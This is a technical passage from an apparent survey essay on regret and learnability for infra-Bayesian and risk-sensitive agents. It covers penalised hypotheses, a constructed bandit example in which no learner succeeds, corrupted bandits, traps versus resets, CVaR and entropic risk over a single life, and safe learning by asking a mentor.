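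Exp3 also has low external regret, which provides another remedy when there are only a few arms. Touching the stove loses 0.4 in any weather, so Exp3 learns to stop touching it. This remedy doesn't extend to robust decision processes. Appel and Kosoy cite a result by Tian and co-authors that, for some of these processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

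## Non-crisp hypotheses: regret when nature pays a penalty

Infra-regret can also be defined for non-crisp hypotheses, such as the one behind entropic risk, under which nature may use any distribution Q but incurs a penalty α(Q). The definition needs one extra term, which can make learning impossible.

### Adding the penalty to the reward

A penalised hypothesis H gives each arm a its own convex penalty function $\alpha_a$. The value of an arm and the best attainable value are

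$$f_H(a)=\min_Q\{E_Q[r]+\alpha_a(Q)\},\qquad V_H=\max_a f_H(a).$$

In round t the learner pulls arm $a_t$ and nature uses the distribution $Q_t$. The penalised infra-regret over T rounds is

$$\max_\nu\Big(T\,V_H-E_\nu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\big(r_t+\alpha_{a_t}(Q_t)\big)\Big]\Big),$$

where ν ranges over every strategy for nature. The penalty takes over the role of the credal set, so if it is always zero or infinite, this is the crisp infra-regret.

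A learner with low regret collects, on average, at least $V_H$ minus nature's average penalty. Take a coin with a reference success rate of 0.9 and the penalty KL(Q‖P), which corresponds to entropic risk at β = 1. The coin's value is −log(0.1 + 0.9e⁻¹) = 0.841. Nature's worst choice for the learner is to lower the success rate to 0.768, at a penalty of 0.073. If nature leaves the rate at 0.9, it incurs no penalty, and a learner that keeps tossing the coin has a regret of −0.059 per round.

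### Which published results allow penalties

Most of the learnability results described so far, including those of Kosoy and of Appel and Kosoy, assume crisp hypotheses. Kosoy has said that it isn't clear how general an agent's infradistributions need to be, and that her work on learning points to a class even narrower than the crisp ones.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in the original infra-Bayesian sequence, is more general. Its hypotheses are built from pairs (λe, b), which are like a-measures except that the weight λ applies to an environment e. A policy's value under a hypothesis is the minimum of λE_e[U] + b over the pairs, where the utility U is a discounted average of the rewards and lies between 0 and 1. Regret and learnability are defined as usual, except that the agent becomes more patient instead of getting a longer horizon.

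The post's main result about learning is that if a class is learnable, the agent that maximises value under a prior over the class also learns it. To prove this for finitely many hypotheses, let $\zeta_i>0$ be the prior weight of hypothesis i and $R_i$ a policy's regret under it. The value under the prior is, up to a rescaling, the weighted average of the values under the hypotheses, so the optimal policy minimises $\sum_i\zeta_iR_i$. Because the class is learnable, some policy makes this sum tend to zero, and the optimal policy's sum is no larger. Regrets measured by worst-case values are never negative, so each $R_i$ is at most the sum divided by $\zeta_i$ and also tends to zero.

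This result doesn't identify any learnable class. But a sufficient condition follows directly from the definitions. Suppose a hypothesis consists of pairs $(\lambda_ie_i,b_i)$, and a policy π has ordinary regret $R(\pi,e_i)$ in environment $e_i$. If $V(e_i)$ is the best value attainable in that environment, the policy's value under the hypothesis is at least

$$\min_i\{\lambda_iV(e_i)+b_i\}-\max_i\lambda_iR(\pi,e_i).$$

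No policy's value can exceed the first term, so regret under the hypothesis is at most the second term. For example, standard algorithms have regret of order √(KT) on every ordinary bandit with K arms. They therefore learn any non-crisp hypothesis made up of ordinary bandits with bounded weights and fixed constants, with average regret of order √(K/T).

The constants here are fixed for the agent's whole life, while U is an average over that life. If nature incurs the penalty KL(Q‖P) once for the entire history and U is at most 1, it never gains from a total penalty above 1, however long the agent lives. Making the coin certain to fail on just one toss carries a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.303, which exceeds that limit. The hypothesis then amounts to entropic risk applied to the average reward. For 1,000 tosses of the 0.9 coin, its value is within 0.0001 of 0.9, so it is barely risk-averse.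 Ordinary bandit algorithms learn such hypotheses because their average reward concentrates near the best mean.

In the penalised infra-regret defined above, nature incurs a new penalty in every round, and the value of the coin stays at 0.841 for any number of tosses. To express this with the post's pairs, we must set b to the average penalty per round, so the hypothesis must change with the horizon or discount rate. The definition of regret and the argument about priors still apply at each horizon, but the sufficient condition no longer helps. This is because a hypothesis now includes environments where a good arm fails for a fixed share of the agent's life before it recovers, and no learner has low ordinary regret in all of the hypothesis's environments.

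### What a limit on the penalty guarantees

Crisp results still apply if nature keeps its penalties small. Let $M_c$ be the crisp hypothesis whose credal set for arm a contains every Q with $\alpha_a(Q)\le c$. These level sets are convex because the penalty functions are. If nature's penalty would be at most c in every round, whichever arm the learner pulled, then $M_c$ is true. For the best arm a* under H, every Q in the level set satisfies

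$$E_Q[r]\ge V_H-\alpha_{a^*}(Q)\ge V_H-c.$$

The value of $M_c$ is therefore at least $V_H-c$. A learner whose crisp infra-regret under $M_c$ is at most B(T) has an average reward of at least

$$V_H-c-\frac{B(T)}{T}.$$

The bound $V_H-c$ is often pessimistic, and the level set itself can give a better one. Write g(c) for the lowest mean reward of the best arm when the penalty is at most c. For the 0.9 coin, the two bounds are:

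| Limit c on the penalty | Lowest success rate g(c) | $V_H-c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.841 |
| 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| 0.073 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.341 |
| 2.303 | 0 | −1.461 |

They agree only at c = 0.073, the penalty for nature's worst choice. The function g is convex, and $V_H-c$ is the line of slope −1 that touches it from below.

The limit c applies to the largest penalty, which can be much larger than the average. Suppose nature makes the coin fail for certain in 1% of rounds and leaves it alone in the others. The largest penalty is 2.303, so the level-set argument guarantees nothing, although the average penalty is only 0.023. The argument has to cover the bad rounds, because Appel and Kosoy count an environment as consistent with a hypothesis only if it satisfies the hypothesis after every history and for every action.

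With finitely many arms, Exp3 closes this gap, because its guarantee against any fixed arm doesn't need a true crisp hypothesis. Let $c_t$ be the penalty that nature would incur in round t if the learner pulled a*. The mean reward of a* in that round is at least $g(c_t)$. Because g is convex, the average of these means is at least g(c̄), where c̄ is the average of the $c_t$. Exp3's average reward is therefore at least

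$$g(\bar c)-\frac{B(T)}{T},$$

with B(T) of order √(KT log K). In the example, g(0.023) is 0.83, so a few large penalties do little harm to the guarantee.

However, c̄ includes rounds in which the learner pulls another arm, while penalised infra-regret counts only the penalties that nature incurs. If the learner rarely pulls the best arm, nature can give that arm very low rewards and still incur an average penalty close to zero, while the learner's reward may be far below $V_H$.

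### Two hypotheses that defeat every learner

A small example, constructed for this text and not taken from the literature, turns this possibility into a proof that learning can fail. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5. There are two hypotheses about arm 2:

- H1: arm 2 is the coin above, with a reference success rate of 0.9, a KL penalty at β = 1 and a value of 0.841.
- H2: arm 2 always gives 0.

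Under H1, nature may also make arm 2 give 0 every time, at a penalty of ln 10 per pull. The learner then sees exactly the same data as under H2, so it behaves in the same way. Let x be the expected fraction of rounds in which it pulls arm 2. Its average regret when nature behaves like this is

$$\text{H1: }\ 0.841-\big[0.5(1-x)+2.303x\big]=0.341-1.803x,\qquad\qquad \text{H2: }\ 0.5x.$$

Both expressions equal 0.074 at x = 0.148, and at any other x one of them exceeds 0.074. Every learner therefore has an average regret of at least 0.074 under one of the hypotheses, however long it plays, even though there are only two arms and two hypotheses.

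A learner can also achieve this rate. It pulls arm 2 with probability 0.148 in each round until it sees a success, which proves H1, and then pulls arm 2 in every round after that. Under H1, nature can either allow an early success, after which the learner's penalised value is at least 0.841 per round, or keep producing zeros at a penalty of 2.303 per pull. Nature can't push the average regret above 0.074 in the long run.

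Different values of x give different compromises. In the table, every learner except the first switches permanently to arm 2 after a success, and each regret is the long-run worst case per round.

| Fraction of pulls of arm 2 while it gives only zeros | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.341 | 0 |
| 0.148 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 0.189 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The policy in the third row is the best one for an infra-Bayesian agent with equal prior weights on the two hypotheses. It pulls arm 2 just often enough that nature gains nothing by imitating H2. If the prior weight of H1 falls below about 0.217, the policy in the first row is better. No prior makes both regrets vanish. This is consistent with the theorem about priors, because that theorem applies only to learnable classes.

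The entropic bandit with the same two hypotheses is easy. On the risk reading, the data come from the reference distribution, so under H1 arm 2 succeeds 90% of the time. The learner can pull arm 2 four times, keep it if it sees at least one success and otherwise switch to arm 1. Under H2, the four pulls add 2 to the regret. Under H1, all four fail with probability 0.0001, so the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 0.34. In the penalised version, regret over 10,000 rounds must be at least 741 under one of the two hypotheses.

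A crisp version would also be easy for the learner. If nature could make arm 2 give 0 without a penalty, H1 would guarantee only the 0.5 from arm 1, and the learner could safely stay on that arm. If nature had to keep the success rate at 0.841 or more, it couldn't produce the long run of zeros. In the penalised version, nature can produce the zeros while the benchmark stays at 0.841, and a learner that avoids arm 2 never collects the penalties that would make up the difference.

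### The unobserved penalty

The regret includes an amount the learner never sees. Seeing nature's distribution would not help it either, because arm 2 gives 0 with certainty in both cases. The hypotheses differ only in whether that distribution has a penalty. By contrast, in the zero-sum games Kosoy discusses, a learner that sees its opponent's moves can use them to estimate the unknown payoffs, because every payoff eventually appears in its rewards.

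Suppose instead that the learner sees the penalty after each pull. It can then run Exp3 on the reward plus the penalty, capped at 1:

$$r_t+\min\{\alpha_{a_t}(Q_t),1\}.$$

This sum lies between 0 and 2, and for the best arm its mean is at least $V_H$ in every round. If the penalty is below 1, the inequality follows from the definition of $V_H$. If the penalty is 1 or more, the sum is at least 1, and $V_H$ is at most 1 as long as the reference distribution has no penalty. The penalised regret is therefore of order √(KT log K), even for unbounded penalties, because of the cap. The learner needs to see only the amount of the penalty, not the hypothesis or the penalty function.

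In the constructed example, one pull of arm 2 would then distinguish H1 from H2, because a reward of zero comes with a penalty of 2.303 under H1 and none under H2. But under H1, Exp3 would come to pull arm 2, whose capped sum is 1, more often than arm 1, which gives 0.5. It would earn almost no actual reward and still have negative regret.

Whether this is sensible depends on what the penalty is. If a manufacturer compensates the learner whenever a machine performs worse than its specification, the learner receives real payments that it can observe, and it is right to keep using a machine that always fails. But Kosoy describes the opponent in a credal-set decision as only a mathematical representation of aversion to unquantifiable uncertainty. If the penalty only expresses how implausible a distribution is, the learner receives no compensation and should prefer the 0.5. Low penalised regret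 is then the wrong goal, so it matters less than it seems that the learner cannot achieve it in the example.

A different accounting rule fits this second interpretation better. One can count the penalty for nature's treatment of the best arm in every round, whether or not the learner pulls it. Exp3's guarantee then gives

$$T\,V_H-E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\big(r_t+\alpha_{a^*}(Q_t^*)\big)\Big]\le B(T),$$

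where $Q_t^*$ is the distribution that nature has prepared for arm a* in round t. This holds for every penalised hypothesis with finitely many arms, and the learner doesn't need to observe any penalty. In the example, imitating H2 now has a penalty of 2.303 per round instead of per pull, so a learner that stays with arm 1 has no regret under H1.

This result requires the learner to randomise, so that nature must prepare both arms without knowing which one the learner will pull. If the learner is predictable, nature can make arm 2 fail only in rounds when the learner will pull it, and keep the reference distribution in all other rounds. Nature then incurs the same penalties as before, and the lower bound of 0.074 holds again.

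### Bandits with adversarial corruption

Corrupted bandits offer a more familiar way to count departures from a reference model. Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme introduced them in 2018. The arms have fixed reference distributions, but an adversary may alter the rewards before the learner sees them. Let $\mu_a$ be the reference mean of arm a and $m_t(a)$ its mean in round t after the adversary's changes. The total corruption is

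$$C=\sum_{t=1}^T\max_a|m_t(a)-\mu_a|.$$

Exp3 again gives a simple bound. The total of the best arm's altered means is at least Tμ* − C, so the learner's expected reward is at least

$$T\mu^*-C-B(T).$$

The loss of C is unavoidable if regret is the gap between the reference mean and the altered rewards, because the adversary can lower every arm's reward equally until its budget runs out.

For a fixed bandit, one can do better on the remaining term. Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin proved in 2021 that Tsallis-INF has regret of order

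$$L+\sqrt{CL},\qquad L=\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i},$$

when regret compares the learner with the best reference arm under the altered rewards. Without corruption this is the usual logarithmic rate, and the learner doesn't need to know C. Measured against the reference mean, the regret can again be larger by C.

Penalties and corruption are related, because a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the mean. With a penalty of KL/β and rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives

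$$|E_Q[r]-E_P[r]|\le\sqrt{\beta\,\alpha(Q)/2}.$$

If c̄ is now the average over rounds of the largest penalty on any arm, pulled or not, the total corruption is at most T√(βc̄/2), so the average corruption tends to zero as c̄ does. A learner with the 0.9 coin then approaches a reward of 0.9 per round, more than the 0.841 that the penalised hypothesis guarantees.

Corruption is also the better measure for rare but large changes. When the coin is certain to fail in 1% of rounds, the average corruption is 0.009, so the corruption bound guarantees 0.891 per round in the long run, compared with 0.83 from the average-penalty bound. The penalty depends on how improbable the change is under the reference model, while corruption depends only on how much reward the change removes.

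The analogy is less useful for persistent changes. If nature lowers the success rate to 0.768 in every round, the corruption is 0.132 per round, or 1,320 over 10,000 rounds. The corruption bound still holds, but regret against the reference mean grows in proportion to T. Under penalised infra-regret, the same behaviour is the expected worst case. A learner that always pulls the coin has no regret, because its expected reward of 0.768 per round plus the penalty of 0.073 equals the benchmark of 0.841.

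Another difference is that C includes changes to arms that the learner doesn't pull. In a harsher version of the problem, the adversary sees the pull first and uses up its budget only on the chosen arm. In the constructed example under this version, a learner that stops pulling arm 2 after ten zeros has faced a total corruption of only 9, but under H1 it loses 0.4 relative to the reference mean in every later round.

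A known limit on nature's total penalty would solve this problem. With a limit of 100, nature could force at most 43 certain failures. The learner could then pull arm 2 about 47 times and reject H1 if every pull returned zero, because four more failures at the reference rate are very unlikely. Under H2, this test would add only 23.5 to the regret. Penalised infra-regret has no such limit, so nature can continue the imitation for as long as the learner keeps checking.

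For richer environments, Appel and Kosoy discuss a related approach that adds a linear term to the regret bound, scaled by the distance between the real environment and the learner's models. They object that this approach usually requires a model to be accurate across the whole state space, but realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. A credal set can leave behavior outside those regions unspecified without adding a linear term, provided the agent can still guarantee itself a useful value.

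## Traps, resets and a single long life

In the penalised example, the learner could keep testing arm 2 indefinitely. A trap allows only one test, because the agent can never undo the consequences. Traps defeat both risk-averse and infra-Bayesian learners, and almost every regret bound so far relies on an assumption that rules out traps.

### Heaven and hell

An agent starts in a state that gives no reward and must move left or right. One move leads to heaven, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to hell, which gives 0. The agent can never leave either. In environment L, heaven is on the left, and in environment R it is on the right. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) uses this example to prove that, for some pairs of environments, no learner can do well in both.

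Let p be the probability that the agent moves left. It has not yet seen anything that distinguishes L from R, so p is the same in both. Over a long life, the average reward tends to p in L and to 1 − p in R, while an agent that knew the environment would get 1. The average regret therefore tends to

$$\text{L: }\ 1-p,\qquad\qquad \text{R: }\ p.$$

These add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2, however long the agent lives. After the first step the agent knows which environment it is in, but knowing this doesn't help it.

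Risk aversion makes the regret larger. Going to heaven for certain is worth 1 under any of the usual risk functionals, while the agent's uncertain average reward is worth at most its mean. Under CVaR at τ = 1/2, every agent has a regret of 1 in one of the environments, because it reaches heaven there with probability at most 1/2, which gives a CVaR of 0.

Choosing by the worst case doesn't help either. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that an ordinary environment is a special case of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, so the proof applies unchanged. One could merge L and R into a single credal set, which makes the best worst-case value 1/2. An agent that flips a fair coin gets this value and has zero infra-regret, but only because the benchmark has dropped from 1 to 1/2.

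Suppose the agent can also choose a third move that gives a reward of 0.6 forever. With the merged credal set, the agent takes this move, which is sensible. If L and R remain separate hypotheses, the move's regret is 0.4 under each, and no other policy has a lower maximum regret.

### How resets remove the problem

The risk-sensitive bounds for decision processes, such as those of Wang and colleagues and of Ruszczyński and Zhang, rely on the reset at the start of every episode. If heaven and hell last only until the end of an episode of H steps, a wrong first guess loses H − 1, and the learner makes it at most once. With H = 100 and 10,000 episodes, a learner that starts with a fair coin flip has a total expected regret of 49.5, or about 0.005 per episode. If the same million steps form one life, its expected regret is about 500,000.

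Appel and Kosoy rely on episodes too. Nature may react to earlier episodes, but the hypothesis lets it choose from the same distributions in every episode. The learner's mistakes therefore can't lower the value that the hypothesis guarantees for the next episode.

Without episodes, the usual assumption is that the environment is *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The essay on performance guarantees reports a theorem of Kosoy's that any class of crisp, communicating hypotheses with finitely many states is learnable, even if the agent can't observe the state directly. Here, communicating means that for any two states, the agent has a policy that gets from one to the other with probability 1, whatever nature does within the hypothesis. Kosoy has noted that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the agent can always force a return to the initial state.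 She calls such environments resettable.

The words "whatever nature does" matter because nature may be able to create a trap even when every transition model is communicating. Suppose a robot in a ditch can try to climb out on the left or on the right. Only the left side works under one transition model, and only the right under another. Both models are communicating. If nature has to pick one model for the robot's whole life, the robot can get out by trying each side once. But an infra-Bayesian hypothesis may let nature choose again after each action. Nature can then make whichever side the robot tries fail, so the ditch is a trap.

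A risk measure can turn an escapable state into a trap in the same way. Suppose each attempt to escape succeeds with probability 0.3 under the reference model. The credal set for CVaR at τ = 1/2 allows the probability of failure to double, up to a limit of 1, so failure can be certain at every attempt. The hypothesis is therefore not communicating, even though the reference model is.

Nature's power must therefore be limited. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that, under the reference model, the influence of the starting state fades at a guaranteed rate whatever the policy. It proves that this remains true of every model nature can choose, provided nature's changes to the probabilities are small relative to the smallest probability. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs only *weak communication*,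 which means that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, except for states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. It shows that nature's worst-case model is itself weakly communicating.

Wang and Si study the case where nature chooses one model and must keep it throughout. If every model it could choose is weakly communicating, a single learner has vanishing average regret under all of them, and so attains the best worst-case average reward. An ordinary learning algorithm may still fall short of that value by a total of order √T, because it keeps exploring. Wang and Si therefore construct a policy that starts with the best response to the worst-case model, tests whether the data fit that model, and begins to learn only if they don't. Its total shortfall stays below a constant, which is in effect a constant infra-regret, but for a single known set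 of models and a nature that cannot switch models.

### Static CVaR over a long life

Without resets, the agent lives a single life of T steps. In a communicating environment, good and bad luck largely cancel over a long life. Under a fixed policy whose long-run average reward doesn't depend on the starting state, the average reward over T steps converges to a constant g as T grows. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how fast it converges. Because rewards are bounded, the CVaR of the average reward also converges to g for any fixed τ above zero.

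At τ = 1/2, the total over 100 tosses of the 0.8 coin had a CVaR of 76.8, or 0.768 per toss. Over 10,000 tosses, the CVaR per toss rises to 0.797, close to the mean of 0.8, so the agent's risk aversion has almost disappeared.

An ordinary learning algorithm can then learn a static CVaR objective without any change. Let g be the best long-run average, and suppose the algorithm's ordinary regret over T steps is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average reward is at least g − B/T except with probability δ, so

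$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big)\ \ge\ g-\frac BT-\frac\delta\tau.$$

Wang and Si cite an algorithm for weakly communicating environments in which B is of order √T log(T/δ). With δ = 1/√T, both losses tend to zero. No policy can do better than g in the limit, because CVaR never exceeds the mean.

Ordinary regret bounds get worse as an environment gets closer to having a trap. In *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) give an algorithm whose regret has the best possible main term. They also prove that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can avoid a further term of order D²SA. Here D is the largest difference that the starting state can make to total reward over a long life. If the agent earns 1 per step outside a ditch and 0 inside it, and climbs out with probability 0.001 per step, then D is 1,000 and D² is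 a million.

With actual traps, the average reward can stay random forever, and CVaR keeps its full effect. Suppose the agent must first choose between 0.7 per step for life and a gamble that leads to heaven with probability 0.8 and to hell otherwise. At τ = 1/2, the gamble has a CVaR of about 0.6 per step over any long life, so the agent should refuse it even though its mean is about 0.8.

But this requires the agent to know the odds. If the probability of heaven were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the gamble would have a CVaR of 0.8 and the agent should accept. The agent can't sample the gamble before deciding. Suppose it accepts with probability w. Because CVaR is convex in the distribution, its regret is at least 0.1w if the probability of heaven is 0.8, and at least 0.1(1 − w) if the probability is 0.9. So in one of these two cases its regret is at least 0.05, however long it lives.

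### Applying CVaR to single rewards

An agent can keep some risk aversion in a communicating environment by applying CVaR to the long-run distribution of single rewards instead of to their average. *Burning RED* (2024) takes this to be the natural meaning of CVaR for average-reward problems. The coin's value then stays at 0.6 forever. This measure is the long-run version of the sequence value used for bandits. It needs an assumption that rules out traps, because otherwise the value would depend on where the agent starts or ends up.

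*Ergodic Risk Measures* argues that an agent with an unending life needs a measure of this kind, because neither static nor nested measures are compatible with continual learning. According to the paper, an agent with a static measure either needs infinite memory or ignores everything after a fixed date. The paper also argues that nested measures are consistent over time, which prevents new observations from changing which outcome the agent considers riskier. This second argument is weak, because time consistency only restricts comparisons that come out the same way whatever the agent observes next. An agent with a nested measure can still prefer one option today and the other after bad news.

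### Why entropic risk does not average out

Entropic risk on the total reward behaves differently from static CVaR, even without a trap. Suppose an agent starts in a state that pays 0. At each step it leaves with probability 0.1 for a state that pays 0.5 for ever. It spends ten steps on average in the first state, which hardly matters in a long life, so its mean reward per step tends to 0.5. At β = 1, however, its entropic value per step tends to 0.105. The table gives each value divided by the number of steps:

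| Steps | Chance of never leaving the first state | Mean | Static CVaR, τ = 1/2 | Entropic value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.174 | 0.020 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.495 | 0.492 | 0.105 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.105 |

To see why, suppose nature keeps the agent in the first state by raising the probability of staying from 0.9 to 1. The KL penalty is log(1/0.9), or 0.105 per step. The agent's reward is zero, so the value including the penalty is also 0.105 per step. If nature lets the agent leave, the value is eventually 0.5 per step. Nature therefore chooses to incur the penalty for the agent's whole life.

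For other values of β, the long-run value is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.105/β. Below β ≈ 0.21, nature would incur too large a penalty by keeping the agent in the first state, so the value equals the mean.

Under static CVaR at τ = 1/2, nature has a single budget of 2 for the agent's whole life. To keep the agent in place for n steps with certainty, nature must multiply the probability of that event by 1/0.9ⁿ. This factor exceeds 2 from the seventh step on, so the delay is negligible in a long life. Under nested CVaR, the budget of 2 renews at each step, and each step needs only a factor of 1/0.9. Nature can therefore hold the agent in the first state for ever without penalty, so the nested value is 0.

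The entropic result also follows from a calculation with eigenvalues. Over T steps, the mean of e^(−βR), where R is the total reward, grows or shrinks like the T-th power of the largest relevant eigenvalue of the matrix with entries e^(−βr(s))P(s′|s). Here, with β = 1, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0 & e^{-0.5}\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.607. Starting from the first state, the larger one dominates, and −log 0.9 is 0.105. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes how this use of eigenvalues connects risk-sensitive control with the Donsker–Varadhan theory of rare events.

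The example adapts one from *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost*, where Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005) work with costs. They show that rewards or costs in states the agent is certain to leave can affect the long-run entropic value if β is large enough. The value can then depend on the starting state even though every policy ends in the same place. In the example, the value is 0.105 from the first state and 0.5 from the second.

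Even a 0.001 chance per step of returning from the second state to the first removes this difference, but the result is unwelcome. The entropic value is about 0.105 from both states, although the mean reward per step is still 0.495. Nature incurs a one-time penalty to bring the agent back to the first state, then keeps it there at 0.105 per step.

With real traps, entropic risk on the total reward makes the agent extremely cautious. Suppose a move leads to heaven with probability 0.999 and to hell with probability 0.001. Nature can make hell certain for a one-off penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9 at β = 1. Averaged over a longer and longer life, this penalty shrinks toward zero, so the entropic value per step also tends to 0. The agent prefers a sure 0.01 per step once its life is longer than about 700 steps, and a smaller β only postpones the switch. The long-run value per step is the same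 for any nonzero trap probability, whereas under CVaR at τ = 1/2 the same gamble is worth 0.998.

### Learning entropic and nested values without resets

For entropic risk over one unending life, recent papers prove convergence or bound the number of samples, but don't bound regret. They start from a Bellman equation with a single long-run value g:

$$g+V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\min_Q\Big(E_{s'\sim Q}[V(s')]+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\|P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

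V(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. In the example without a way back, this equation has no solution at β = 1. The second state gives a reward of 0.5 forever, so g must be 0.5. In the first state, nature can keep the agent in place, so the right-hand side is at most V(s) + 0.105, which is less than the left-hand side, V(s) + 0.5.

Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, avoid such cases by assuming that every fixed policy visits every state again and again, without a periodic pattern. Their algorithms estimate the eigenvalue that determines g by repeatedly applying a sampled version of the matrix and rescaling the result. The algorithms learn from one continuous trajectory and need on the order of 1/ε² samples to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the environment.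 Mirza and colleagues describe these as the first finite-time guarantees for this objective that don't require a model of the environment.

The assumption is much stronger than requiring the environment to be communicating. For example, an environment is communicating if the agent can either stay in a state or move to another, and can always come back. But the policy "always stay" never visits the other state, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The bound on the estimation error also doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses while it collects the data, which is what regret measures.

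Sassone and Pang (2026), in *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains*, make a similar assumption and prove that their algorithm converges with probability 1. It estimates the values and nature's worst-case transition probabilities together, updating the probabilities faster. In simulations of a queue, its errors were smaller and less variable than those of an earlier algorithm, especially in short runs. However, the new algorithm draws a simulated transition for every state and action in each round. A learner with such a simulator can sample transitions from a trap without entering it, so traps don't hinder its data collection.

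Wang and Delage (2025) study nested risk measures in *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-Aware MDPs*. They divide the nested value of the first T steps by T, and prove that a planning method and a Q-learning algorithm converge to the best long-run value. Their result again depends on a Bellman equation with a single g, which they state holds only under certain assumptions. The equation also fails for nested CVaR in the example, because the value is 0 from the first state and 0.5 from the second.

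### Learning when traps are possible

Some definitions of success ignore traps, for example by comparing the agent with the best policy *from its current state*. An agent in a trap where every action is equally bad then has no further regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reject this standard for high-stakes uses, since a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

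Plaut and colleagues propose letting the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. In the heaven-and-hell example, one question on the first step is enough. Knowing when to ask is harder if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice. They assume that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learned in one state applies approximately in similar ones. The agent asks when a state is unlike those it has asked about before.

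Under some further standard assumptions, the agent's regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so it gradually stops needing help, without resets or prior knowledge of the environment. For states described by n numbers, the regret bound grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. At n = 5 the exponent is 11/12, so the bound is about 316,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants. The guarantee is therefore weak unless n is small or the agent runs for a very long time.

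Regret here is measured against the mentor, not the best policy. If the mentor would walk into hell, an agent that follows has no regret. Plaut and colleagues report that an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) avoids this weakness. In her setting, the agent approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result requires finitely many states and hypotheses, and the agent has to compute a Bayesian posterior.

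Other work gives the agent a safe baseline, a policy it knows from the start to be safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that some regret bounds of this kind also require that the baseline satisfy the safety constraint by a margin, that the agent observe how unsafe its actions are, and that it get periodic resets. In the heaven-and-hell example, the third move, which gives a reward of 0.6 forever, is a safe baseline. It protects the agent from hell but gives no information about where heaven is, so the regret of 0.4 remains.

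A Bayesian agent can instead minimise *Bayesian regret*, the average of its regrets under the different hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. A policy that minimises it exists even when the class isn't learnable. If the only moves are left and right, an agent that gives L a prior probability of 0.99 goes left and has a Bayesian regret of 0.01. With equal probabilities, its Bayesian regret is 0.5. Neither figure shrinks as the agent lives longer, and an agent that was almost certain of L still goes to hell if it is in R.

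If the sure 0.6 is also available, a Bayesian agent takes it unless it gives L or R a probability above 0.6. An infra-Bayesian agent that merges L and R into one credal set always takes the sure 0.6. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats L and R as separate hypotheses with equal weights behaves exactly like the Bayesian one.
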